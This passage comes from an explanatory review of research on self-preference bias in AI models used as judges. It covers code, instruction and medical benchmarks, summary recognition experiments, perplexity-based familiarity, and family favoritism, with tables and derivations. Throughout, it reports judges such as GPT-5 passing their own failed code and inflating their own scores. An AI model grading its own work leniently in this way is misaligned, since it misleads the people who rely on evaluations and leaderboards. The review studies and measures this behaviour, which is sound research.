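| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.9% (115 of 578) | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
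| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% (396 of 1,042) | 22.3% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% (1,172 of 1,962) | 61.5% | 1.0 | 74% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% (60 of 953) | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

### How a ratio of 20 fits with 97 percent accuracy

GPT-5 seems to be both the most accurate judge and by far the most biased. Its accuracy is calculated over all of its more than 68,000 verdicts on the twelve models, most of which concern code that works. GPT-5's own code failed only 337 tests, and GPT-5 overlooked 128 of those failures. These errors make up about 0.2 percent of its verdicts, so they barely affect its accuracy.

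GPT-5's ratio is 20 because it missed 38 percent of its own failures but only 1.9 percent of those by unrelated models. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same share of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it also missed 22 percent of other models' failures. The ratio is so sensitive to the comparison rate that it is a poor guide to how many points a model gains. Still, a judge that misses 38 percent of its own failures is unreliable on its own code.

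GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than those of weaker models. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Both estimates are well above 1, but they are imprecise because they come from only 209 and 247 tests. A related check weakened the result for GPT-OSS 120B, whose ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 on the code that was hardest to judge but stayed high on easier code.

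Even this comparison does not rule out explanations other than favoritism, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when it writes a program and when it judges that program, yet detect a different mistake in Claude's.

### Pairwise comparison shows the strongest effect

Pombal and colleagues also tested whether the judging format affects self-preference. On IFEval, nine openly available models judged the same answers by the same criteria in four ways: one criterion at a time, all criteria at once, with a single score, and by choosing between two answers. Self-preference was clearly strongest when the judge chose between two answers. The other three formats gave similar, smaller effects, with slightly more self-preference when the judge saw one criterion at a time.

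Pombal and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers side by side makes it easier for a judge to pick out its own. Another possible reason is that a judge that slightly favors its own answer can choose it in a comparison, but gives both answers the same score on a coarse scale. The test left out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost, so the ranking of formats may not hold for the strongest judges.

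Longer reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84 to 92 percent when it reasoned more, but its ratio also rose, from 1.0 to about 1.6.

### Up to 11 points on HealthBench

Many HealthBench criteria are matters of opinion, so no program can check them. Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote among five judges as the reference, with one judge from each model family: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how far each judge's score for a model differed from the reference, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency.

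Gemma 3 4B gave its own answers 10.9 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave its own 4.6, a margin that could decide the order of leading models. Scale squeezing, in which a judge scores weak answers too high and strong answers too low, explains neither result. It would have lowered GPT-5's score for itself, because GPT-5 wrote the best answers of the twelve models. It would also have led Gemma 3 4B to give the most extra points to the two Llama models, which wrote the weakest answers, but they received only 1.6 and 0.5.

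On HealthBench, six judges gave themselves significantly more points than the reference did, four gave themselves significantly fewer, and two showed no clear difference. Pombal and colleagues still see a general pattern of judges favoring themselves. A judge that is more lenient toward its own failures can also give itself too low a score. Gemma 3 27B marked its own failures as passes 1.1 times as often as those of unrelated models, yet its score for itself was 1.1 points too low. A strong answer has fewer failures that could be marked as passes, so leniency raises its score less than it raises a weak answer's.

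The reference may hide part of the bias because it includes a vote from every model family. When the researchers removed OpenAI's vote, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and slightly stronger on criteria that describe a fault. The estimate for communication is very uncertain.

### Twenty models on answers of equal quality

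Yang and colleagues used pairwise comparison throughout, on pairs of answers to which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given nearly equal scores. Their 20 judges ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, and also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. The measure is

β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often the judge chooses its own answer in both orders, and ρ₀ is how often it chooses a given answer in both orders when neither answer is its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose itself in 74.1 percent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Its β was therefore +0.307, the highest of all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, because it chose itself in only 19.3 percent of pairs.

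Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored the others' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Stronger models were not fairer. Of the thirteen judges that could reliably recognize a much better answer, six favored themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavored themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. A model's bias also showed no clear relation to the average quality of its own answers. According to the abstract, greater ability sometimes goes with more bias, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient to support that.

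The baseline probably does not remove a judge's general preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues expect it to. Each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that prefers the longer answer chooses the target in one case and rejects it in the other, so its preference averages out of the baseline. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, and it corrects for verdicts that change with the order. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still have a positive β.

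The breakdown by type of task deserves little weight, because two tables in the paper contradict each other. For the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B on text generation, one gives a β of 0.86 and the other 0.34.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both this experiment and that of Pombal and colleagues, and the results differ in direction, so a single number for a model's self-preference would be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored its own answers to general questions when the answers were of equal quality, showed no clear bias on HealthBench's ratio, and wrongly accepted its own failed code 1.8 times as often as failed code from unrelated models.

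### Checks by the makers of new benchmarks

Several new benchmarks use competing models as judges and test whether those judges favor their own answers. *K-Bench* (2026), which covers scientific requests to agents, takes the gap between a judge's score for itself and its scores for the other models, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' scores. This removes the effects of the judge's strictness and of real differences in quality. GPT-5.6 Sol had an excess of 0.83, about twice the difference in score between first and second place on the leaderboard. It was the strictest of the three judges, but much less strict with its own answers.

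*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models that read both text and images grade each other's conversations and their own. It measured self-preference as the gap between the grade a model gave itself and the grade expected from its leniency as a judge and its quality as a graded model. Suppose the average grade is 55, and a model gives 60 on average but usually receives 50. Its expected grade for itself is 55, so if it gives itself 58, its self-preference is 3 points. All eleven models favored themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The choice of judge affected grades far more, with averages ranging from 40 points for the strictest judge to 72 for the most lenient.

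In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, three judges graded five models using the same rubrics and reference answers. Claude Opus 5 gave itself 31.5 points, while the other two judges gave it 30.0 and 31.7. Its score for itself was 0.65 points above their average, but across all five models its scores were 1.1 points above their average, so it was slightly less generous to itself than to the five models overall. All three judges ranked the models in the same order. A reference answer probably leaves a judge little room to apply its own standards, though this is one model on one test.

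*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined which texts different models select. The models shared a strong preference for text written by language models, but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. The paper describes self-preference across the field as "a real but small, heterogeneous and largely style-carried effect".

Few of these recent tests use human labels. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does, and it also subtracts the excess favor that six control judges show. Claude Sonnet 4 still favored two earlier Claude models by 6.3 and 7.6 points. This result shows preference for a model's family, not for its own answers, but it makes it less likely that the favoritism found in other tests is only disagreement among models.

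### Why most of the effect can be an artifact and still leave this much

Roytburg and colleagues traced about 90 percent of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. This is compatible with eight out of eight medical judges favoring themselves, because the measures have different baselines. The 90 percent is a share of all votes for a judge's own losing answers, including guesses. The 2026 measures first subtract a comparison, either the outside judges' ranks, the judge's errors on other models' failures, or its verdicts on other pairs. They therefore already exclude much of what the matched-wrong-answer control removes, and are closer to the excess that remained after that control.

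The 2026 measures still do not isolate favor toward oneself. A judge's opinion of an answer can reflect three things:

- how good the answer is, as far as all judges can tell
- how well it fits the judge's own standards and beliefs
- any extra credit because the judge wrote it

Answer Rank Bias holds the answer fixed and changes only the judge, so differences in answer quality cancel out. Differences in the judges' standards remain, and they nearly always benefit a judge's own answers, because the same model wrote those answers to the same standards.

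Suppose a model favors medical answers that begin with the dose and then list the exceptions. It writes its own answers that way and, as a judge, ranks such answers first. It would rank another model's answer in that form just as highly, so it gives its own answers no special treatment, but its Answer Rank Bias is still positive. Mistakes have the same effect, because a model that has learned an outdated dose will write it and later approve it, while better-informed judges mark the answer down.

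Both cases count as self-preference under the broad definition, and both distort a leaderboard equally. To separate them from cases where the judge favors an answer because it wrote it, researchers would need answers from other models that share the judge's standards and mistakes. The check on answers with the same wrong conclusion came closest to this, and three large models from 2024 still favored their own answers in that check. Nobody has yet published that check for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

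## Whether judges favor text because they recognize it as theirs

A judge might favor its own answers because it recognizes them as its own. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and tested it on news summaries. If they are right, disguising a text's style should remove the bias. If judges instead favor any text they find easy to predict, the bias has little to do with authorship, and another model's text can benefit equally.

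The hypothesis has two versions. The first is that models better at recognizing their own text also favor it more. The second is that a judge favors a particular summary because it recognizes that summary as its own. Panickssery and colleagues tested the first version and say their experiments cannot settle the second.

### How well the 2024 models recognized their own summaries

The study used 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which came with human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also summarized the articles. They wrote one sentence of at most 30 words for each XSUM article, and three or four highlights of fewer than 20 words each for each CNN/DailyMail article. The researchers standardized punctuation and initial capitals so that formatting would not reveal a summary's source.

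Each model then read pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. For each pair, it had to answer "1" or "2" to say which summary it had written and, separately, which it preferred. The scores below are its confidence in its own summary, averaged over both orders of the two summaries, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
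|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

According to the paper, GPT-4 identified its own text with 73.5 percent accuracy, and all three models scored above 50 percent. The margin was tiny for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 fell slightly below chance on CNN. Llama 2's answers on CNN depended entirely on the order of the summaries. GPT-4 gave the same answer in both orders for 62 percent of the CNN pairs, and 96 percent of those answers were right. On XSUM, it was consistent for 69 percent of the pairs, and 78 percent of those answers were right.

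Some of the models' skill at recognizing their own text may be skill at telling machine text from human text. All three models did best when the other summary was written by a person, and Llama 2 could pick out its own summaries only in that case. GPT-4 was also no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although the researchers had expected less similar models to be easier to tell apart.

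The models did worse when they saw one summary at a time and had to say whether they had written it. Llama 2 gave "yes" a probability of about 0.72 for every source, including people, and GPT-3.5 gave it between 0.77 and 0.89. GPT-4 stayed below 0.20 for every source, including itself, although its answers still carried some information about the author. A model may therefore claim a text as its own without recognizing it.

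Results also changed with the task. Panickssery and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ranked in the reverse of their order on summaries. In *TuringMirror*, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues asked models to pick out their own ten-sentence fables. GPT-4 was right less than half the time, and GPT-3.5 did better. In a study by Koo and colleagues, GPT-4 favored its own answers to questions less than GPT-3.5 did. The 73.5 percent figure therefore describes one kind of text and one model, which its developer has long since replaced.

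### Training a model to recognize itself

A comparison of three models cannot show much, so Panickssery and colleagues directly changed the models' ability to recognize their own text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on one task) using pairs of summaries labeled to show which one the model had written. They then asked the tuned models both questions again, using articles left out of the training.

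They also ran control experiments in which they instead trained the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. The table gives some of the results for GPT-3.5.

| What GPT-3.5 was trained on | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
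| Own text, 10 XSUM examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Own text, 500 XSUM examples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Own text, 500 CNN examples | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Readability, XSUM | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Length, CNN | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vowel count, CNN | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always "1", either collection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Self-preference rose as recognition rose, and the effects of training on one collection carried over to the other. The relationship between the recognition and self-preference scores is nearly linear. In all 34 pairs of scores for GPT-3.5, trained and untrained, the two scores differ by at most 0.10.

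The evidence from Llama 2 is much weaker. The paper reports that both models passed 90 percent accuracy after 500 examples, but its detailed results support this only for GPT-3.5. Llama 2's recognition scores at that point ranged from 0.45 to 0.79. Two tables are also hard to reconcile. After training on XSUM, Llama 2 has a recognition score of 0.45 on that collection in one table, but in the other it picks the right summary in both orders for 65 percent of the pairs and the wrong one for only 8 percent.

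The evidence for the straight line therefore comes mostly from GPT-3.5, since the researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4. The paper gives no error bars or significance tests for these scores. Its main numbers are the same in the preprint by Panickssery and colleagues and in the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### What the control experiments can and cannot rule out

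The controls show that fine-tuning does not by itself make GPT-3.5 favor its own text. Training it to answer "1" or to answer at random left both scores at 0.50, and some other controls lowered self-preference far below its starting point.

Panickssery and colleagues also found that the control runs fall on the same line as the others, and they take this as support for their hypothesis. The control runs on length suggest another explanation. After training on CNN, GPT-3.5 probably kept choosing the longer summary whatever the question was. If its own summaries were usually shorter, it would both fail to identify them as its own and rank them lower. Its recognition and preference scores would then fall together because both depend on length, even if recognition had no effect on preference.

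A similar habit could explain the main result. A model that has learned to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote might keep picking it when asked which one it prefers, because the two questions use nearly the same prompt and the same two answers. After GPT-3.5 was trained to answer "1" to one question, it also answered "1" to the other, so what it learned spread between them.

One set of results counts against so simple an explanation. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate single summaries from 1 to 5, which is a different task from choosing between two. The score is the share of the two ratings' total that went to its own summary, so 0.5 means equal ratings. After training on 500 XSUM examples, the score on XSUM changed as follows:

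| Author of the other summary | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claude 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A score of 0.75 means that GPT-3.5 rated its own text three times as high as the other text, so learning to recognize its own text changed how it scored. But the change was by far the largest in comparisons with human writing, and there was almost none in comparisons with GPT-4's. Much of what the model learned may have been to rate human summaries lower. Training on readability, which has nothing to do with authorship, also raised the score against human writers, to 0.62.

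### Does preference come first?

A model could also identify a summary as its own because the summary is better. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' writing, which would have justified a stronger preference. They had judges compare the fine-tuned models' summaries with the original models' summaries. On average, the judges slightly favored the originals, with a preference of 0.46 for the new summaries. That preference exceeded 0.51 in only 22 percent of the combinations of judge and collection. These figures exclude fine-tuning runs that damaged the models' writing, some so badly that, according to the preprint, the summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2".

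Comparing the quality of the texts rules out better writing as the reason for the rise, but it cannot detect whether a model is guessing based on its preferences. A model that cannot tell which summary it wrote may assume that the one it prefers is its own, and its recognition score would then follow its preference.

GPT-4 can strongly prefer its own summary without clearly recognizing it. On the CNN dataset, it preferred its own summary in both presentation orders for 87.7 percent of the pairs but identified it in both orders for only 59.5 percent. So for at least 28 percent of the pairs, it preferred its own summary in both orders without identifying it in both. On XSUM, the same subtraction gives only about 5 percent. Weak recognition could still have influenced some of these choices.

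The study also measured how closely the two answers go together from pair to pair, using Kendall's τ. To compute it, researchers take every two pairs of summaries and check whether the one with the higher confidence in authorship also has the stronger preference. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (cases that agree − cases that disagree) / all cases

For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, the correlation (τ) between recognition and preference was 0.41 without fine-tuning, which means the two agreed in about 70 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. After training on 500 XSUM examples, τ was 0.74, or 87 percent agreement. Recognition and preference are clearly linked in individual judgments, but the correlation would be just as high if preference came first or if a third factor, such as length, drove both.

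Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that correlation does not prove their hypothesis, and that a proof would need tools that did not yet exist for examining the inside of a model. The preprint also contains an argument that the published version drops. If a model recognizes its own text by its wordiness, then training it on length will change both recognition and preference, and length is its means of recognition rather than a rival cause of the preference. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any feature that changes both scores could count as a means of recognition.

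### The 2026 rerun finds no excess to explain

All of this assumes that the models favor their own summaries more than the summaries' quality justifies. The published study tested that assumption with 20 human annotators, who made 900 judgments on 300 pairs of summaries. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57 percent of the time and to Llama 2's 63 percent, and GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58 percent. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was out of proportion to the difference in quality.

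However, GPT-4's overall score of 0.91 on CNN makes the gap look larger than it is, because it includes comparisons with human summaries, where every model's self-preference was strongest. The annotators compared only summaries by models.

Roytburg and colleagues reran the summarization experiment with their matched control, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries had lost. The rates are percentages, and the middle column is calculated by subtraction.

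| Judge and articles | Chooses its own losing summary | Chooses another model's losing summary | Excess | Losing summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 46.8 | 69.0 | −22.2 | 114 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 50.0 | 69.8 | −19.8 | 173 |

All 50 combinations of judge and task outside news summaries have a higher excess than these. If recognition made GPT-4 favor its own text, GPT-4 should have chosen its own losing summaries more often than the substitutes, but it chose them far less often. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because the effect it was meant to explain disappears in two of the models first used to test it.

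The samples are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The p-values, from a one-sided test for a difference above zero, were 0.98 in one case and 1.000 in the other three. A p-value of 0.98 on this test means that a result this far below zero would occur only about 2 percent of the time if there were no real difference.

The choice of substitutes is a bigger concern, because all of them are newer than the judges they were matched with. GPT-4's substitutes were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, and GPT-3.5's were three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If the newer models lost by smaller margins, a fair judge would choose their summaries more often, and the excess would be negative even without any bias against the judge's own text. The same-wrong-answer check does not apply to summaries, because they have no single answer to match.

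GPT-5's labels could push the result in the same direction. GPT-5 comes from the same developer as both judges and may share some of their preferences. It might then label a GPT-4 summary the loser only when the summary was clearly poor, but label the substitutes' summaries losers more readily. GPT-4's losing summaries would be worse on average than the substitutes', so a judge with a mild preference for its own summaries could still choose them less often than the substitutes'. Roytburg and colleagues tuned GPT-5's instructions with a small amount of human checking, but people did not label the full set.

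The negative figures are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries, but better evidence that it has no large bias in their favor. The substitutes and the labels would have to have lowered the result by about 20 points for the true bias to be even zero. In the rerun, when GPT-5 rated GPT-4's summary as the worse one, GPT-4 chose it only about half the time. Much of the self-preference behind GPT-4's score of 0.91 therefore seems to have involved summaries that GPT-5 also rated higher, either because they were better or because the two models favor similar summaries.

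Roytburg and colleagues did not measure recognition or test any fine-tuned models, so their results do not overturn the linear relationship between recognition and self-preference reported in 2024. That finding shows that training can raise both together in GPT-3.5, but it does not explain why a judge without such training favors its own text.

### Newer judges and the code they claim as theirs

The best recent support for the hypothesis comes from an appendix by Pombal and colleagues. Their tests on code and simple instructions use a program to check correctness, so the doubts about GPT-5's labels do not apply. They asked nine openly available judges from 2025 whether they had written each output. They then split each judge's own outputs into those it claimed and those it did not, and computed the self-preference ratio for each group. A ratio of 1 means the judge shows no extra leniency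 toward its own failures. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Test | Judge claims the output | Judge does not claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| Simple instructions (IFEval) | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |

The judges passed failed code almost twice as often when they claimed it as theirs as when it came from unrelated models, and they were stricter than usual with their own code when they did not claim it. On IFEval, the intervals for claimed and unclaimed outputs overlap. On HealthBench, the judges were no more lenient than usual even toward the answers they claimed, although they were stricter with those they did not claim. The HealthBench reference vote includes some of the judges being tested.

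Pombal and colleagues interpret the split as agreeing with the 2024 study. Their analysis extends that study by using newer models and counting only errors in the judge's own favor. But the judges sorted the outputs themselves, and they may have sorted them by something other than authorship.

A judge may claim code as its own because the code looks right to it. Suppose a judge reads two of its own failed programs. It notices the mistake in the first, so it rejects that program and denies having written it. It misses the mistake in the second, so it passes that program and claims it. Claims and leniency would then be correlated even though claiming the code did not cause the leniency. The ratio of 0.72 fits this account well, because if recognition were the only cause of self-preference, a judge should treat its own unrecognized code like anyone else's, with a ratio near 1.

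The figures also pool nine judges that differ widely. On code, Qwen3 4B had an overall ratio of 2.2 and Gemma 3 12B had 1.0. If Qwen3 4B claimed most of its programs and Gemma 3 12B claimed few, the pooled figures would show a gap even if claiming a program made no difference to either judge. Separate results for each judge would show whether this happened.

A judge's claim that it wrote an output also doesn't show that it can recognize its own work. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer "yes" whoever had written the summary, and a judge like that would claim nearly all of its own outputs. Failed code that a judge wrongly claims, but another model wrote, would be more informative. If the judge were lenient toward that code too, this would suggest that it favors what it identifies as its own, even mistakenly, though the code might simply have looked correct to it. The split also leaves out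 the two Claude models and GPT-5, which had by far the highest ratio on code.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change whether a judge treats a text as its own without changing the text. They could do this by adding an authorship label to the prompt or by intervening inside the model. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and N. Panickssery, 2024) takes the second approach. It examines a direction, or pattern in the model's internal activity, tied to whether Llama 3 8B treats a text as its own. Roytburg and colleagues list the work among methods for steering a model by changing such patterns. If shifting this direction also changed which of two equally good texts the model preferred, that would be much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than any of the correlations so far.

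## Familiar text and preference for models of the same family

A judge may favor its own text without recognizing it. Language models learn by predicting text, and a model's own output is usually the easiest text for it to predict. If judges give extra credit to predictable text, they will favor themselves as a side effect. They will also favor predictable text by other authors, especially models of the same family, which have similar training data. A bias that depends on recognition should instead help only text that the judge takes for its own.

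### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. The model reads the text one token at a time, and at each step researchers record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token i, given everything before it))

Here log is the natural logarithm. The result is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Take two texts of two tokens each:

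- Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5: perplexity = 1 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 2
- Probabilities 0.5 and 0.125: perplexity = 1 / √(0.5 × 0.125) = 4

The second text is less predictable to the model. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The same text can have a low perplexity for one model and a high one for another.

### The origin of the familiarity account

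Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiarity causes self-preference. They took 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people had voted on pairs of answers by different models, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs.

The measure is how much more often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer than when they prefer another model's. GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (94.5 percent) when people preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 pairs (42.4 percent) when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.52, was the highest among the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had the next highest scores, and three models scored slightly below zero.

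Guessing cannot produce a high score here, because a judge that flips a coin would agree half the time in both situations and score zero. But mistaken human votes can raise the score, so the figure of 0.52 is probably too high. GPT-4's answers won 88 percent of these pairs, and if people had voted for the wrong answer at random in 5 percent of them, about 100 of the 278 apparent losses would really have been wins.

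To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues needed each judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair. They could not obtain it for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they used the six open models. They subtracted one answer's perplexity from the other's and grouped the pairs by the difference. In each group, they counted how often the judge chose the first answer and how often people did. The human votes matter because a predictable answer may also be a better one.

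Four of the six judges (the two Vicuna models, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b) favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Wataoka and colleagues then compared pairs that contained the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. All six judges also assigned lower perplexity to their own answers on average. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from perplexity and that authorship adds little.

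Two of the researchers' results fit the familiarity explanation less well. Oasst-pythia-12b found its own answers more predictable and favored predictable answers more than people did, yet it showed no self-preference. Its preference for familiar text may have been too weak to produce one. GPT-4 had by far the strongest self-preference, but the researchers could not measure its perplexity. They later tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favored low-perplexity answers more than people did. Because the conversations contained no answers by those models, this test measured their preference for familiar text but not self-preference.

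Wataoka and colleagues use examples to offer a somewhat different explanation for GPT-4. In one, a user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, then listed common blue things. GPT-3.5 gave only a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, while GPT-4 preferred its own. Neither answer contains an error, so the choice depends on whether the opening caveat makes the answer better. GPT-4's training had presumably taught it that such caveats are good, which would affect both how it wrote and how it judged.

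### Measuring favor toward a family

Researchers can separate the effects of familiarity and authorship by testing a judge on text from related models, which is familiar to the judge but not written by it. This is hard to do with the judge's own text, because that text is nearly always familiar too. *Who Judges Matters* uses related models from four open families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI.

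The experiment used 194 prompts. Four families form six pairs, and one judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer received 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers.

A simple test for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others. By this measure, Qwen's judge looks strongly biased, since it gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families 0.460 on average, a gap of 0.160. Yi's judge looks nearly unbiased, since it gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, a gap of −0.004.

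Both impressions are wrong, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The other three judges gave Qwen an average score of 0.544 and Yi 0.421. Each model's own judge scored it only 0.076 higher than that.

### Why comparing judges removes quality

Every comparison divides one point between two answers. Each prompt has six pairs, so a judge hands out six points, and each family takes part in three of the pairs. The four families' averages with any one judge therefore always add up to 6 / 3 = 2, and their mean is 0.5. A judge cannot be generous to everyone. This allows a simple description of the support that judge j gives to family c:

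P(j,c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j,c)

The term b(c) is the family's general strength, measured as how far its average support from all four judges lies above or below 0.5. The term γ(j,c) is how far judge j's support for the family lies above or below that average. By definition, the b terms sum to zero, and so do the γ terms for each judge and for each family.

For a family f, the derivation takes three steps:

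1. The judge from family f gives its own family 0.5 + b(f) + γ(f,f). Because the judge's averages must have a mean of 0.5, the other three families get 0.5 − [b(f) + γ(f,f)] / 3 on average. The gap between the two is (4/3)·[b(f) + γ(f,f)], which includes the family's strength.
2. The other three judges give family f an average of 0.5 + b(f) − γ(f,f) / 3, because the γ terms for one family add up to zero.
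3. Subtracting this from the support of the family's own judge gives (4/3)·γ(f,f). The strength b(f) appears in both figures and cancels.

For Qwen, the four judges' average support is 0.563, so b is 0.063. Four thirds of b is 0.084, which equals the misleading gap of 0.160 minus the lift of 0.076.

The table gives all four families. The two middle columns follow from the rule that each judge's averages add up to 2.

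| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the others | Misleading gap | Other judges' support for the family | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

All four lifts are statistically significant. They range from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and average 6.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

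The lifts slightly overstate how much each judge favors its own family, because the other judges used for comparison favor their own families too. When Yi's judge favors Yi over Qwen, it lowers the support Qwen gets from other judges, so Qwen's own judge appears to favor Qwen more than it does. If each judge added a fixed amount to its own family in every comparison and had no other preferences, the lifts would correspond to about 7 points of favor from Gemma's judge, 6 each from Qwen's and Yi's, and about 1 from Llama's. The average would be 5 points, compared with an average lift of 6.7.

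### Does quality still play a part?

Comparing judges controls for quality that all four can detect, but a judge could still detect merits in its own family's outputs that the others miss. The researchers checked this with human labels for 400 pairs. Two raters agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those could be matched with verdicts from all four judges.

They then fitted a regression that predicts a judge's support for an answer from several factors, including whether the two come from the same model family. Adding the human verdict raised the family coefficient slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382, whereas it should have fallen if related judges were merely better at spotting good answers. Controlling for answer length, similarity of style and overall strength also changed the coefficient little in the full data. With those controls, an answer's odds of winning are about 35 percent higher when the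 judge comes from its family.

The human check is limited because the raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs (kappa = 0.48), and the pairs they agreed on probably had the clearest differences in quality.

Inconsistent judging also affects the size of the lifts. The judges contradicted themselves in 55 percent of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma's judge did so in 79 percent. Ordinary uncertainty cannot explain these rates, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50 percent. Gemma's judge must have mostly followed position. Each contradiction gives both answers half a point, which hides any real preference on that pair. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21 points, but these pairs come disproportionately from the more consistent judges,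 so *Who Judges Matters* rightly does not treat 21 points as the true figure.

### How much of the lift goes with familiarity

The researchers also measured how well each judge could predict the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others. By the formula above, these correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so answers from a judge's own family were much more familiar to it.

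They then added this measure to the regression. Judges favored answers they could predict more easily, and the family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, or by 61 percent. The increase in the odds of winning for answers from the judge's own family fell from about 35 percent to 12 percent. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

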